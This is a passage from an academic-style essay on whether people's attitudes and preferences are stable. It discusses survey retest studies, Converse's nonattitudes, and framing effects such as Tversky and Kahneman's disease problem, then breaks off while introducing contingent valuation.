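A shorter gap gives people even less time to hear news that could change their answers. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, put the same question to people twice within a single survey, with a few similar questions in between. Most questions offered a choice between two policies or candidates that differed in several respects, which makes a repeat hard to spot. When Clayton and colleagues used this design with 9,472 people, nobody mentioned having seen a question before. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had flipped a coin.

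Jenke and King also reexamined a 1948 election study in which people stated their vote twice, a month apart. Between 11% and 33% changed their answer, depending on the assumptions made about those who dropped out. So a month's delay may add little to the disagreement that appears within minutes.

The simplest test of stability over time is to give people the same choice between two options twice. On a given question, nearly a quarter of people chose differently the second time. This could mean that a person's attitude changed, that it stayed the same but an answer was careless, or that the person had no attitude to begin with.

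### Stored and constructed attitudes

Psychologists disagree about what people consult when they answer such questions. According to Russell Fazio, an attitude is a link in memory between an object and an evaluation, and encountering the object activates the evaluation automatically. Timothy Wilson and Sara Hodges call such theories "file-drawer" models, because they imply that people retrieve an evaluation like a file. In Wilson and Hodges's own model, people make up an attitude when they need one, drawing on a large store of ideas that often conflict. Schwarz (2007) defends a similar view in *Attitude Construction*.

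Schwarz argues that even if people construct their attitudes afresh each time, they reach similar judgements when similar considerations come to mind. Suppose Farah rates her job on Monday and again on Friday. The same considerations are likely to occur to her if the setting is the same, and some, such as her pay, may occur to her in any setting. Thinking about her pay on Monday also makes it easier to think of on Friday. Her rating will also stay the same if different considerations come to mind but are equally favourable.

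The same theory predicts when her rating will change. Suppose she scores each consideration from −5 to +5 and takes the average. On Monday she thinks of five considerations, each worth +2. On Friday she also remembers an old quarrel with her manager, worth −3, and her rating drops from 2 to about 1.2. If she had thought of only one +2 consideration on Monday, remembering the quarrel would have lowered her rating from 2 to −0.5, and she would now dislike her job. Evaluations based on many considerations that point the same way should therefore be more stable than evaluations based on only a few, or on considerations that conflict.

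*Differential Stability* describes two experiments that fit this explanation. Both used the Implicit Association Test, which infers people's associations from how quickly they sort words or pictures. Scores on a version that measured anxiety were more stable over two weeks when a relevant picture, such as a snake, appeared in the background. Pictures had a similar effect on a test of racial attitudes. On the construction account, the picture brings the same thoughts to mind on both occasions. A defender of stored attitudes could reply that it helps people retrieve the same stored attitude.

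Other evidence is harder for the storage account to explain. Schwarz cites experiments in which people responded automatically to objects that were new to them, for which they could not have stored an evaluation. He also notes that people with strong attitudes are harder to persuade, as one would expect if they had stored a firm evaluation. But a review by Krosnick and Abelson rejected the hypothesis that the context of a question affects such people less. Schwarz suggests that people scrutinise arguments from others but treat thoughts prompted by an earlier question as their own.

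Schwarz does not think any experiment could settle the dispute, and he argues for his view on grounds of simplicity. The time test can be applied without settling the dispute, because whether a utility function can represent someone over time depends on whether their ranking stays the same, not on whether they construct it afresh each day or look it up.

### Telling noise from lasting change

Researchers usually measure stability over time with a retest correlation, the correlation between two measurements of the same people on the same question at different times. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same relative position and 0 if the earlier answers do not help to predict the later ones. Krueger and Schkade (2007), in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, set out the standard model of what lowers it. Each answer y is the sum of a true value y* and a random error e. The reliability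 of the question is the share of the variation in answers that comes from true differences between people:

R = var(y*) / (var(y*) + var(e)).

The retest correlation equals R multiplied by s, the correlation between the true values at the two times. If true values do not change, s is 1 and the retest correlation equals R. With only two waves of a survey, we cannot tell whether a retest correlation of 0.50 comes from a perfectly reliable question about attitudes that change (R = 1, s = 0.50) or a noisy question about attitudes that don't (R = 0.50, s = 1).

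A third wave can, given some assumptions. Write r12 for the correlation between waves 1 and 2, and so on. Then:

r12 = R × s12

r23 = R × s23

r13 = R × s12 × s23

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives r12 × r23 / r13 = R. Suppose r12 and r23 are both 0.50 and r13 is 0.45. Then R = 0.50 × 0.50 / 0.45, or about 0.56, and the true stability between adjacent waves is 0.50 / 0.56, or about 0.90, so most of the apparent instability is noise.

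The calculation works because noise lowers every correlation equally, however far apart the waves are, while lasting changes accumulate. In this example, r13 would be 0.50 if there were only noise and 0.25 if there were only lasting change.

The method assumes that:

- errors are unrelated to people's true values and to their errors in other waves;
- the question is equally reliable in every wave;
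- a person's true value at wave 1 helps to predict the value at wave 3 only through the value at wave 2.

The assumption about errors fails when people remember their last answer and repeat it. If this raised r12 and r23 from 0.50 to 0.55 and left r13 at 0.45, estimated reliability would rise to 0.67 and estimated stability would fall to 0.82. The assumption about wave 2 fails when people drift away from a settled view and later return to it, and the calculation then treats some of the drift as noise. Small samples also make the results imprecise. With 230 people, the standard error of a correlation of 0.50 is about 0.05, as large as the gap between r12 and r13 in the original example.

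Even when the assumptions hold, "noise" includes any influence that has disappeared by the next wave. If Farah rates her job poorly because she remembers a quarrel, and a month later she doesn't think of it, the method counts the low rating as an error, even though she may have reported exactly how she felt. The three-wave calculation separates lasting changes from temporary ones, but it cannot distinguish a temporary change in a person's evaluation from a mistake in reporting it.

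### Do some people have no attitude at all?

The political scientist Philip Converse analyzed three waves of interviews with American voters, from 1956, 1958 and 1960. On policy questions, he found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5 between waves two years apart, and the correlations over four years were typically as high. If all three correlations are 0.4, the formula gives a reliability of 0.4 and a true stability of 1, which means the answers contained a great deal of noise but almost no lasting change. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews the long argument that followed Converse's findings.

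Converse agreed that real changes of opinion were not the explanation, and noted that the overall division of opinion had hardly shifted. He proposed that some people had a real opinion and gave it every time, while others had what he called non-attitudes and answered more or less at random, to oblige the interviewer or to avoid looking ignorant. This "black-and-white" model fitted the answers about the government's role in power and housing almost perfectly, and came close on the other issues. In the most extreme case, it implied that up to 80% of people had no real position.

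Achen (1975) reanalysed the data with a model that allowed for vague questions and answer categories, and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to that vagueness. He thought the voters had stable attitudes that the questions measured badly. Robert Erikson also reanalysed the panel and concluded that the black-and-white model could not be literally true.

It is surprisingly difficult to choose between these views by looking at the answers. Imagine a question with two possible answers and a public that divides evenly between them, and suppose that 23% of people change their answer when asked again, as in Jenke and King's surveys. Here are two populations that would produce this result:

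- Mixed: 46% of people flip a coin each time, and the other 54% always give the same answer.
- Uniform: everyone leans one way, and gives the answer they lean towards about 87% of the time.

Many people in the mixed population have no attitude, while everybody in the uniform population has one. Yet in either population, about 65.5% of people would give the same answer in all three waves. Among people who changed their answer between the first and second waves, the second answer would not help to predict the third in either population. So a good fit to three waves is weak evidence that people divide into Converse's two kinds. A fourth wave would help to distinguish the populations, because about 17% of the mixed population would give each answer twice, compared with 8% of the uniform population.

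Other evidence suggests that some people do lack opinions. Smith describes an experiment in the 1978 General Social Survey, which asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. Mentioning "don't know" as a possible answer raised the share of people who gave it from 4.7% to 22.4%. In an earlier study, between 14% and 47% of people who could not define a term in a question still gave an opinion on the issue. *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement* (1991) adds that older people and those with less schooling gave the least reliable answers, which would be odd if vague wording were the only problem. But vague wording may also confuse some people more than others, and Smith doubts there is a sharp line between having an attitude and not having one.

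Zaller and Feldman think Converse and Achen both wrongly assume that a person with an opinion normally has a single coherent one. In their model, most people hold conflicting considerations on most issues, and answer based on whichever ones come to mind. They cite Vincent Sartori, whom Jennifer Hochschild interviewed about whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought the rich were mostly undeserving, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats", and he could not decide. Sartori clearly had views on the subject, but it would be misleading to say he had a fixed answer that Hochschild failed to measure.

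This model also explains why earlier questions affect later answers. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, the figure was 73%, presumably because the earlier question made people think of fairness.

Jenke and King tested several of these explanations. In four experiments they compared old survey questions with improved versions, which had clearer labels or asked about one thing at a time. The improvements had no statistically significant effect on how many people changed their answer. They also put the same introductory question before the survey question both times, to bring the same considerations to mind, and report that instability hardly fell. They attribute the instability to "intrinsic human stochasticity", meaning that people's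 responses are partly random even when they have preferences and the question is a good one.

Their results count against Achen's view that unstable answers are mainly due to the questions. They count less strongly against Zaller and Feldman's view, which allows that what people recall depends partly on chance, because an observer can't easily tell whether someone chose at random or whether random recall determined the choice.

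### Ratings of life and of social groups

Political questions may be an unfair test, since many people rarely think about foreign aid or the ownership of power stations, whereas everyone has some experience of their own life. Krueger and Schkade paid 229 working women in Texas to complete the same questionnaire on two Thursdays, two weeks apart. The women said how satisfied they were with their lives, then divided the previous day into episodes and rated how they had felt during each. In *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*, people answered both single questions and a scale that combines five statements about life satisfaction, and they did so twice, 26.6 days apart on average.

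| Measure | Gap | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life, one question (Krueger and Schkade) | 2 weeks | 0.59 |
| Satisfaction with life at home (Krueger and Schkade) | 2 weeks | 0.74 |
| Positive minus negative feelings during a day (Krueger and Schkade) | 2 weeks | 0.64 |
| Household income (Krueger and Schkade) | 2 weeks | 0.96 |
| Life evaluation, single questions (*Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*) | about 4 weeks | about 0.67 |
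| Life satisfaction, five statements (*Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*) | about 4 weeks | about 0.80 |

The correlation of 0.59 over two weeks seems to be low mostly because of passing influences on each answer, rather than quick changes in people's satisfaction with their lives. Krueger and Schkade note that earlier researchers had found correlations of only 0.40 to 0.66 when they asked single questions about life satisfaction twice within an hour, so answers given two weeks apart agree no less than answers given an hour apart. The five-statement scale also supports this explanation, because averaging several answers from the same day reduces random error but could not make a changeable attitude more stable.

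Mood is one of the passing influences. Researchers have shifted people's reported life satisfaction by arranging for them to find a dime before they filled in a questionnaire. Michael Eid and Ed Diener measured 249 students three times, four weeks apart, and used a statistical model to separate basic stability from the effects of the situation and random error. The situation accounted for between 4% and 25% of the variation in their measures of feeling and satisfaction. After removing its influence, they estimated the stability of life satisfaction at about 0.90.

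Earlier studies of the five-statement scale found retest correlations of 0.83 after two weeks and 0.84 after a month, but one found 0.54 after four years. The studies used different samples, so the comparison is rough, but we would expect such a drop if people's satisfaction changed slowly as their lives did.

*Temporal Stability of Implicit and Explicit Measures* (Gawronski, Morrison and colleagues, 2017) found that implicit measures, which rely on quick reactions, were less stable over time than explicit measures, which ask people directly. In two studies covering self-concept, racial attitudes and political attitudes, the average retest correlation was 0.54 for implicit measures and 0.75 for explicit ones. Many psychologists had hoped that implicit measures would get past short-term fluctuations to a more permanent attitude. Noise in the tests seems to explain the difference only partly,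 because the implicit measures were about as consistent as the explicit ones within a single session. *Implicit attitude measures* describes a study that tested attitudes to black and white people four times, two weeks apart, and found that estimates of stability rose after a correction for inconsistency between items.

The time test concerns how one person ranks different things, but these correlations are based on comparisons between people, so none of them is quite that test. If everyone preferred mountains to the sea on Monday and the sea to mountains on Friday, and the differences between people's ratings stayed the same, every retest correlation would be 1 even though everyone would fail the test. High retest correlations make it likely that an attitude endures, but the best way to measure reversals is to ask people to rank or choose again.

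### Repeating a choice

We can compare choices with ratings by converting the share of people who change their answer into a retest correlation. If a share D of people change their answer to a question with two options, and a share p choose the first option each time, the correlation is 1 − D / (2p(1 − p)). In Jenke and King's surveys D was 0.23, which gives a correlation of 0.54 if answers split evenly and 0.45 if they split 70 to 30. People's choices over a few minutes were therefore a little less stable than Texan women's ratings of their lives over two weeks.

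This comparison is biased in favor of the ratings, because the women had thought about their lives before, while Jenke and King's respondents were mostly choosing between invented candidates or policies that they had never seen. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, argue that people construct their preferences when they are new to a kind of product and develop stable ones with experience. For example, until he has used a pram, a new father may not know whether he prefers a heavy, steady one or a light one that is easy to push.

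To study this from the beginning, Hoeffler and Ariely needed something that nobody had experience of choosing. They picked unpleasant noises, which varied in loudness, in length and in how many points the listener earned towards payment. Each of 84 students first went through 20 rounds of one of four kinds of practice:

- reading descriptions of noises;
- reading the descriptions and hearing the noises;
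- choosing between two noises when one was plainly better, because it was equally loud and long but earned more points, and then hearing it;
- choosing between two noises when each had some advantage, and then hearing the one chosen.

A typical hard choice was between six seconds of noise at loudness 6 for 0.15 points and six seconds at loudness 7 for 0.40 points. All the students then compared every possible pair from a new set of ten noises. Those who had practised on hard choices developed stable preferences fastest. In two further studies, making a choice also increased stability, as did making choices repeatedly.

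Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that economists' assumption that people already have preferences is a good approximation for experienced consumers, while the construction account is a good approximation for beginners. This seems right, though the students may have adopted a ranking through practice, as may the traders in the experimental markets.

Economists often use choices between gambles to estimate how willing a person is to take risks. *Human Preferences and Risky Choices* (Frontiers in Psychology, 2012), a collection of short articles, includes opposing views on whether there is a stable quantity to estimate. Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum argued that conceptual and methodological problems had so far kept researchers from producing evidence of stable, measurable risk preferences. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer responded to the charge of inconsistency by arguing that a person can use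 the same simple strategies throughout and still behave differently in different environments. Stephen Jones and Mike Oaksford found that preferences were more stable when people made decisions about transactions than when they chose between gambles.

Much of this dispute concerns whether someone who is cautious in one kind of task is also cautious in another. A person could be cautious in only one of them and still make the same choice whenever the same gamble came up. Even so, the dispute means we can't safely assume that choices about gambles reflect something more permanent than ratings do.

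Nick Chater, Petter Johansson and Lars Hall took the most sceptical position in the collection, arguing that people have no risk preferences and that their past choices, or their explanations of those choices, directly shape later ones. Johansson and Hall are known for their work on choice blindness. In their experiments, the experimenter secretly swaps a person's answer for a different one and asks them to explain it. People often fail to notice the swap and defend an answer they did not give.

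Choice blindness makes it harder to infer a stable attitude from repeated answers. If explaining a choice makes people more likely to repeat it, then on Friday they may be agreeing with what they remember of Monday's answer, and a swapped answer could become as stable as one they actually gave. The three-wave calculation would not reliably detect this, because it assumes that an error in one wave does not carry over to the next. Still, choice blindness does not prove that people had no attitude when they first answered, since they may have had a weak one or trusted the experimenter's record over their own memory.

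The available figures therefore do not support the idea that attitudes are less stable than preferences measured by choices. The explicit attitudes that Gawronski and colleagues measured had a retest correlation of 0.75, compared with about 0.5 for Jenke and King's repeated choices. A fair comparison would use the same people, objects and interval for both, and familiarity with the objects might matter more than whether people rate them or choose between them. For both ratings and choices, a single answer predicts a person's next answer poorly, and an average of several predicts it much better. Random utility models, in which each option has a fixed average utility plus a random term, can account for this kind of instability. They less easily explain changes that occur reliably when someone alters the context or wording, so Kahneman and colleagues' case against preferences has to rely mainly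 on those changes.

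## One object under two descriptions

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports a case in which the share of people choosing an option fell from 72% to 22% when the question gave the number of deaths instead of survivors. Random variation alone would have left the share roughly the same. Whether people are making a mistake here depends on whether the two wordings describe the same thing, and on how easily people can tell that they do.

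Logicians call a context extensional if replacing one name with another for the same thing never makes a true sentence false. The morning star and the evening star are both the planet Venus, so if the morning star is smaller than the Sun, the evening star is too. Sentences about what someone knows are not extensional, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* explains. Someone who has never looked at the sky can know that the morning star is the morning star, but may not know that the morning star is the evening star.

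Wanting, like knowing, depends on how its object is described. In the Greek story, Oedipus marries Jocasta, the queen of Thebes, without realising that she is his mother. In marrying the queen he marries his mother, but although he wants to marry the queen, it would be wrong to say that he wants to marry his mother.

Arrow (1981), in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, argued that rational choice is extensional, a requirement "so elementary that we hardly notice it". What people choose should depend on which options they have, not on how those options are described. Suppose a household's income and all prices double. The household can afford the same goods as before, so economists assume that it will buy the same goods, even though all the figures in its budget have changed.

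Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call the same requirement invariance, but they define it more carefully. Two descriptions should lead to the same choice if the person would agree on reflection that they describe the same problem, even when the person does not stop to reflect. Taken literally, Arrow's version would count Oedipus as inconsistent for wanting to marry Jocasta but not his mother, since these were the same option. He would not violate Tversky and Kahneman's version, because he could not have worked out who Jocasta was by reflection alone.

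Arrow and Tversky and Kahneman all illustrate the requirement with a study of lung cancer treatments by McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky. Some participants saw how many patients out of 100 were still alive at each stage:

| Patients alive out of 100 | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| After the treatment | 90 | 100 |
| After one year | 68 | 77 |
| After five years | 34 | 22 |

Others saw how many had died, so "90 live" became "10 die". Of the 247 people who saw the survival figures, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who saw the deaths. Arrow reports that support for surgery among physicians fell from 84% to 50%. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that cutting immediate deaths from 10 to none seems a bigger improvement than raising survivors from 90 to 100.

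Grüne-Yanoff (2016), in *Framing*, points out that none of the standard sets of axioms for expected utility states the requirement that these participants violated. The axioms apply to options that a theorist has already written in a standard form, such as a list of outcomes with their probabilities. By then, two wordings of the same option have become a single description. Tversky and Kahneman note that people make this kind of conversion automatically when they look at things. For example, a white circle still looks white and circular when seen at an angle in dim light. People do not seem to do the same with the options they choose between.

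### When the agent is at fault

Oedipus valued one marriage differently under two descriptions because he lacked a fact about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) gives another example, in which your neighbour Mike is, unknown to you, Jack the Ripper. You would happily invite Mike to dinner but would never invite Jack the Ripper. This may put you in danger, but there is nothing wrong with your preferences. You would need more evidence to choose better, and thinking harder about the evidence you have would not help.

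In other cases a person has all the necessary information but has not worked out that two descriptions are equivalent. Some equivalences are so hard to work out that nobody could reasonably blame the person for missing them. For example, a mathematician in 1900 might be offered two tickets, one that pays $10 if 1 + 1 = 2 and one that pays $10 if Fermat's Last Theorem is true. Both tickets pay $10 in every possible circumstance, because both statements are necessary truths. But nobody had proved the theorem yet, so the mathematician could sensibly pay more for the first ticket. The standard possible-worlds model of belief does not allow for this, because it implies that people believe every logical consequence of what they believe. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

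Other equivalences take only a minute's arithmetic. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to examine two decisions together and then make both:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000.

In the first decision 84% of people took the sure gain, in the second 87% took the gamble on the loss, and 73% did both. Together, those two choices give a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. The opposite combination, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, so each result is $10 better at the same odds. When 86 other people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one.

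These participants did make a mistake, and apparently one they could recognise, since Tversky and Kahneman report that people are very surprised to learn what they have chosen. A modified version with real payoffs produced a similar pattern, so the mistake did not arise simply because the money was imaginary. But they also accept that it can be reasonable to act on the description that comes most readily to mind, since looking for alternatives takes effort. How serious the mistake is therefore depends on how hard it was to avoid and how much was at stake. Someone who manages several investments, for example, might need a computer to discover that a different combination would be better.

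Finally, the equivalence may be obvious. Anyone who understands percentages knows that meat that is 5% fat is 95% fat-free. Carla rates the pack higher under the second label, and neither ignorance nor difficulty excuses her. She may not have thought of the other label when she saw the first one, but converting between them takes about a second. If valuing one thing differently under two descriptions is ever a failure of the agent, it is a failure in this case. Her best defence would be that she infers something about the meat from the choice of label, but then she isn't responding to the words alone.

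### What utilities are assigned to

Whether a difference in evaluation counts as a violation depends on what a utility function assigns numbers to. Leonard Savage's theory, the best known among economists, assigns utilities to outcomes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, these outcomes must be specific in every way that matters to the agent. "I drink lemonade this weekend" is not specific enough for someone who likes lemonade better in hot weather. Savage represents the agent's ignorance with a list of possible states of the world, and an act leads to one outcome in each state.

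In Oedipus's case, the outcomes have to specify whether his bride is his mother. We could give them these invented utilities:

| Act | The queen is not his mother | The queen is his mother |
|---|---|---|
| Marry the queen | 100 | −10,000 |
| Marry his mother, whoever she is | −10,000 | −10,000 |

If Oedipus thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the queen is his mother, the expected utility of marrying her is 0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × (−10,000) = 89.9. The expected utility of marrying his mother is −10,000. When he learns the truth, the probability of the left-hand column falls to zero, and both acts have an expected utility of −10,000. The utilities in the table stay the same.

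Richard Jeffrey's theory assigns numbers, which he called desirabilities, to propositions. Philosophers commonly identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true, where a possible world is a complete way things could be. If p can be true in several mutually exclusive ways p₁, p₂ and so on, then

Des(p) = Des(p₁) × P(p₁ given p) + Des(p₂) × P(p₂ given p) + …

"I marry the queen" can be true whether or not she is Oedipus's mother, so the formula gives 89.9 again. "I marry my mother" has a desirability of −10,000. Jeffrey's theory allows the difference because the two descriptions only happen to fit the same woman, and there are possible worlds in which Oedipus marries the queen but not his mother.

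"This meat is 5% fat" and "this meat is 95% fat-free" are true in exactly the same possible worlds, so they express one proposition, which can have only one desirability. According to Grüne-Yanoff, *Framing Effects as Violations of Extensionality*, by Bourgeois-Gironde and Giraud, proves that Jeffrey's theory contains extensionality as an implicit axiom.

In the logician's strict sense, desirability is not extensional. A strictly extensional operator treats any two true sentences alike, but "it is raining" and "my house is on fire" can both be true without being equally desirable. Jeffrey's desirabilities are intensional, meaning that two sentences must have the same desirability only if they are true in all the same worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "hyperintensional" for attitudes that distinguish even between such sentences. For example, it says people are more inclined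 to expect success when told they have a 40% chance of getting a job than when told they have a 60% chance of failing to get it. Some of the literature on framing calls such effects intensional, which can be confusing.

If the objects of preference are Jeffrey's propositions, Carla is at fault and Oedipus is not, as it should be, but the mathematician of 1900 is also at fault. Both of the mathematician's tickets pay out in every possible world, so "I win $10 if Fermat's Last Theorem is true" is the same proposition as "I win $10 if 1 + 1 = 2". Names cause a similar problem. Many philosophers hold that a proper name picks out the same person in every possible world. If so, and if "Jack the Ripper" works as a name, dining with Mike and dining with Jack the Ripper are the same proposition. To represent your preference for dining with Mike, we would have to replace "Jack the Ripper" with a description,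 such as "the man who committed the murders".

A theorist could avoid both problems by assigning utilities to sentences. Each wording would then have its own utility, so the mathematician's preference would be consistent, but so would Carla's. Sentences also make poor objects of choice. If the shop prints both labels on one pack, Carla has two utilities for it and no single value to use in deciding whether to buy it.

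None of these choices of object separates the excusable cases from the inexcusable ones, because none reflects how hard it is to see that two descriptions are equivalent. The best standard seems to be Jeffrey's propositions, with allowances for equivalences that are hard to see. Tversky and Kahneman's definition is close to this, since it covers only equivalences that a person would recognise on reflection.

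### The disease problem

The best-known test of extensionality asks people to imagine that the United States is preparing for an outbreak of an unusual disease, which experts expect to kill 600 people. They have to choose between two programmes to combat it. Tversky and Kahneman gave one version to 152 students and another to 155:

| | Wording | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved, sure option | 200 people will be saved | 72% |
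| Lives saved, gamble | 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 probability that no people will be saved | 28% |
| Deaths, sure option | 400 people will die | 22% |
| Deaths, gamble | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 probability that 600 people will die | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so the two sure options are the same, and so are the two gambles. Each student saw only one version, but the groups were large enough that chance cannot explain a difference of 50 percentage points. If the groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they seen the other version. Tversky and Kahneman observed the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

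They explain it with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. According to the theory, people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and each additional gain or loss matters less the further it is from that point. When the options are described in terms of lives saved, the reference point is that everyone dies, so survivors are gains, whereas when they are described in terms of deaths, the reference point is that everyone lives, so deaths are losses.

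To see how this produces a reversal, ignore the theory's separate treatment of probabilities and suppose the value of a gain is the square root of the number of people saved, and the value of a loss is minus the square root of the number who die. Saving 200 people for certain is worth about 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth 24.5 / 3, or about 8.2, so the sure option is better. Losing 400 people for certain is worth −20, and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 is worth about −16.3, so the gamble is better. If value were proportional to the number of lives, the two options would tie under either wording.

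The disease problem has a weakness as a test, which is that people may be indifferent between its two options. Both save 200 people on average, so anyone who cares only about the average number of survivors will rank them equally. A utility function can represent such a person even if the wording decides the choice, because the wording only breaks a tie. It seems unlikely that half of the students were exactly indifferent, but the disease problem alone does not rule this out.

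In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, the options differ in expected value, and one participant in ten played for real money. In one version, 85 people faced a two-stage game with a 75% chance of leaving with nothing at the first stage and a 25% chance of reaching the second, where they would get either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. They had to choose between the two before the game began. In the other version, 81 people chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. Since 25% of 80% is 20%, the versions offer the same chances of the same prizes. But 74% chose the $30 in the two-stage game, and only 42% did in the simpler version.

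Tversky and Kahneman call this a pseudocertainty effect. People find certainty especially attractive, and they imagine that they have already reached the second stage, where the $30 is certain, even though they will probably get nothing.

### How large and how general the effects are

We can compare these results by how far the wording moved people's choices:

| Problem | Option | One wording | Other wording | Difference in percentage points |
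|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Sure option | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| Lung cancer, all participants | Radiation | 18% | 44% | 26 |
| Lung cancer, physicians | Radiation | 16% | 50% | 34 |
| Two-stage game | $30 | 74% | 42% | 32 |

These effects are large but probably not typical. Tversky and Kahneman presented their problems as selected illustrations, and psychologists naturally select the ones that show an effect most strongly.

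Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis, which Grüne-Yanoff summarises, combined 230 effect sizes from 136 research reports. Overall, they confirmed the effect of framing, but they varied a great deal. Four of the ten experimental designs Kühberger distinguished were ineffective, including those that used clinical reasoning and the evaluation of objects. The effect tended to be smaller the more an experiment differed from the original disease problem. A review by Levin and colleagues in the same year likewise found that choices were more likely to reverse in studies that resembled the disease problem.

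Kühberger concluded that the evidence was too varied for anyone to speak of "the framing effect". Good evidence shows that wording can reverse choices between a sure option and a gamble, but there is less reason to expect a given change of wording to matter elsewhere, such as on a ballot paper or a menu.

Levin and colleagues distinguish the framing of risky choices from attribute framing, which redescribes one feature of a single object. Examples are the meat labels and a glass described as half full or half empty. Attribute framing is closer to the original notion of an attitude, because a person can evaluate the meat without choosing between options or thinking about risk. It also needs a different explanation, because the reversal in the square-root example came from comparing a sure thing with a gamble, and the meat example involves no gamble. A positive label might make people think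 of good features, much as Farah's rating of her job depends on which considerations come to mind.

A description can also change how likely something seems. Grüne-Yanoff describes research by Tversky and Koehler in which people estimated the probability that a randomly selected person would die from an accident. Their estimates were lower when the wording was just "an accident" than when it listed car crashes, plane crashes, fires, drowning and so on. Someone who makes this mistake could pay more for insurance that lists the accidents it covers, even if their utilities for every outcome stayed the same. So when two wordings produce different evaluations, we can't assume that the person's values have changed.

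Most of these experiments gave each version to a different group. Asking the same people both questions is a more direct test of whether individuals are inconsistent. Kahneman and Tversky's *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), in a passage that Grüne-Yanoff quotes, reports that the failures persist even when the same people answer both questions within a few minutes. It also reports that the failures are as common among sophisticated people as among naive ones, and compares them to perceptual illusions. In such an illusion, one line can still look longer than another to someone who knows they are equal.

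Nearly a quarter of Jenke and King's respondents changed their answer to an identical question, so some people would contradict themselves even without a change of wording. Random changes should largely cancel out, but framing should push people in one direction. In the disease problem, many more people should switch from the sure option to the gamble when the wording changes to deaths than from the gamble to the sure option. The direction of the changes is therefore better evidence of framing than the number of people who contradict themselves.

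People may also answer two questions a few minutes apart without seeing that they are the same question. When Tversky and Kahneman added up the pairs of gambles, making it obvious which was better, the mistakes disappeared. They conclude that people respect extensionality when they can easily see that it applies, and often violate it when they can't. This suggests that many framing effects come from people not noticing an equivalence, and fewer from people who notice it and still want to choose differently.

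### Does "200 saved" mean "at least 200"?

In ordinary conversation, people often use a number to mean "at least that many." Someone who says "I have $20" when a friend needs to borrow $20 may well have more. If people read the disease problem this way, "200 people will be saved" means that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" means that at least 400 will. The first allows for more than 200 survivors and the second for fewer, so in Jeffrey's terms they are different propositions, and their desirabilities may differ.

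The reversal could then be sensible. Suppose Gita takes "200 will be saved" to mean that either 200 or 300 people will survive, with equal probability, and "400 will die" to mean that either 400 or 500 will die, again with equal probability. She then expects the sure option to leave an average of 250 survivors in the first version and 150 in the second. The gamble saves an average of 200 in both versions, because its two outcomes, that all 600 people survive or that no one does, can't be read as minimums. If Gita wants to save as many people as possible on average, she should choose the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second, as most of the students did.

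The original instructions were to assume that the figures were the "exact scientific estimate" of the consequences, which is evidence against this reading. But people may still have thought the phrase allowed for extra survivors, and it would be better to test how they understood the numbers.

One test is to describe the sure option completely, for example by saying that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not. According to Grüne-Yanoff, the framing effect disappeared when Kühberger (1995) and David Mandel (2001) specified the sure options in full. We should expect this if incomplete descriptions had led people to believe that the outcomes differed.

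Prospect theory can explain the same result. A complete description mentions both survivors and deaths, so it may prevent people from treating the outcome purely as a gain or purely as a loss. Grüne-Yanoff suggests another explanation, that people take an incomplete description as an implicit recommendation. Adding only the word "exactly" to the original wording helps separate these possibilities, because "exactly 200 people will be saved" rules out additional survivors without mentioning the deaths. If the effect persists after that change, the "at least" reading cannot be the whole explanation.

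Even if the objection succeeds against the disease problem, it applies less well elsewhere. In the lung cancer study, "90 live" is a count of what happens to 100 patients, and few people would take it to mean that 95 might live. In the two-stage game, nobody has a reason to think that a sure win of $30 might be $40, and both versions describe the prizes in the same words. People seem to have overlooked a simple multiplication in that game.

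## What attitudes stated in dollars measure

The three tests concern only the order in which people rank things. Contingent valuation needs more than an order, because it aims to put a dollar value on a public good. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The state and federal governments could claim compensation, but much of the damage was to things that nobody buys and few people visit. Someone in Ohio who will never go to Alaska may still care whether seabirds live there. Economists call this nonuse value, which the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* describes as the value people place on a good simply because it exists.

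Market prices do not measure nonuse value. Researchers instead describe a programme to a sample of households, ask what each would pay for it, and multiply the average by the number of households in the country. An average of $80 across 100 million households gives a value of $8 billion.

These answers have an exact meaning if households have preferences. Write u(q, m) for the utility of a state of the environment q together with an income m. The most a household would pay to get from q₀ to a better state q₁ is the sum w for which

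u(q₁, m − w) = u(q₀, m).

An ordinal utility function is enough to fix w, because amounts of money are among the things the household ranks. But if a household has no such ranking, there is no w for it to report, and its answer of $80 only shows that it cares about the birds. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, set out what an analyst has to assume before treating the answers as measures of welfare:

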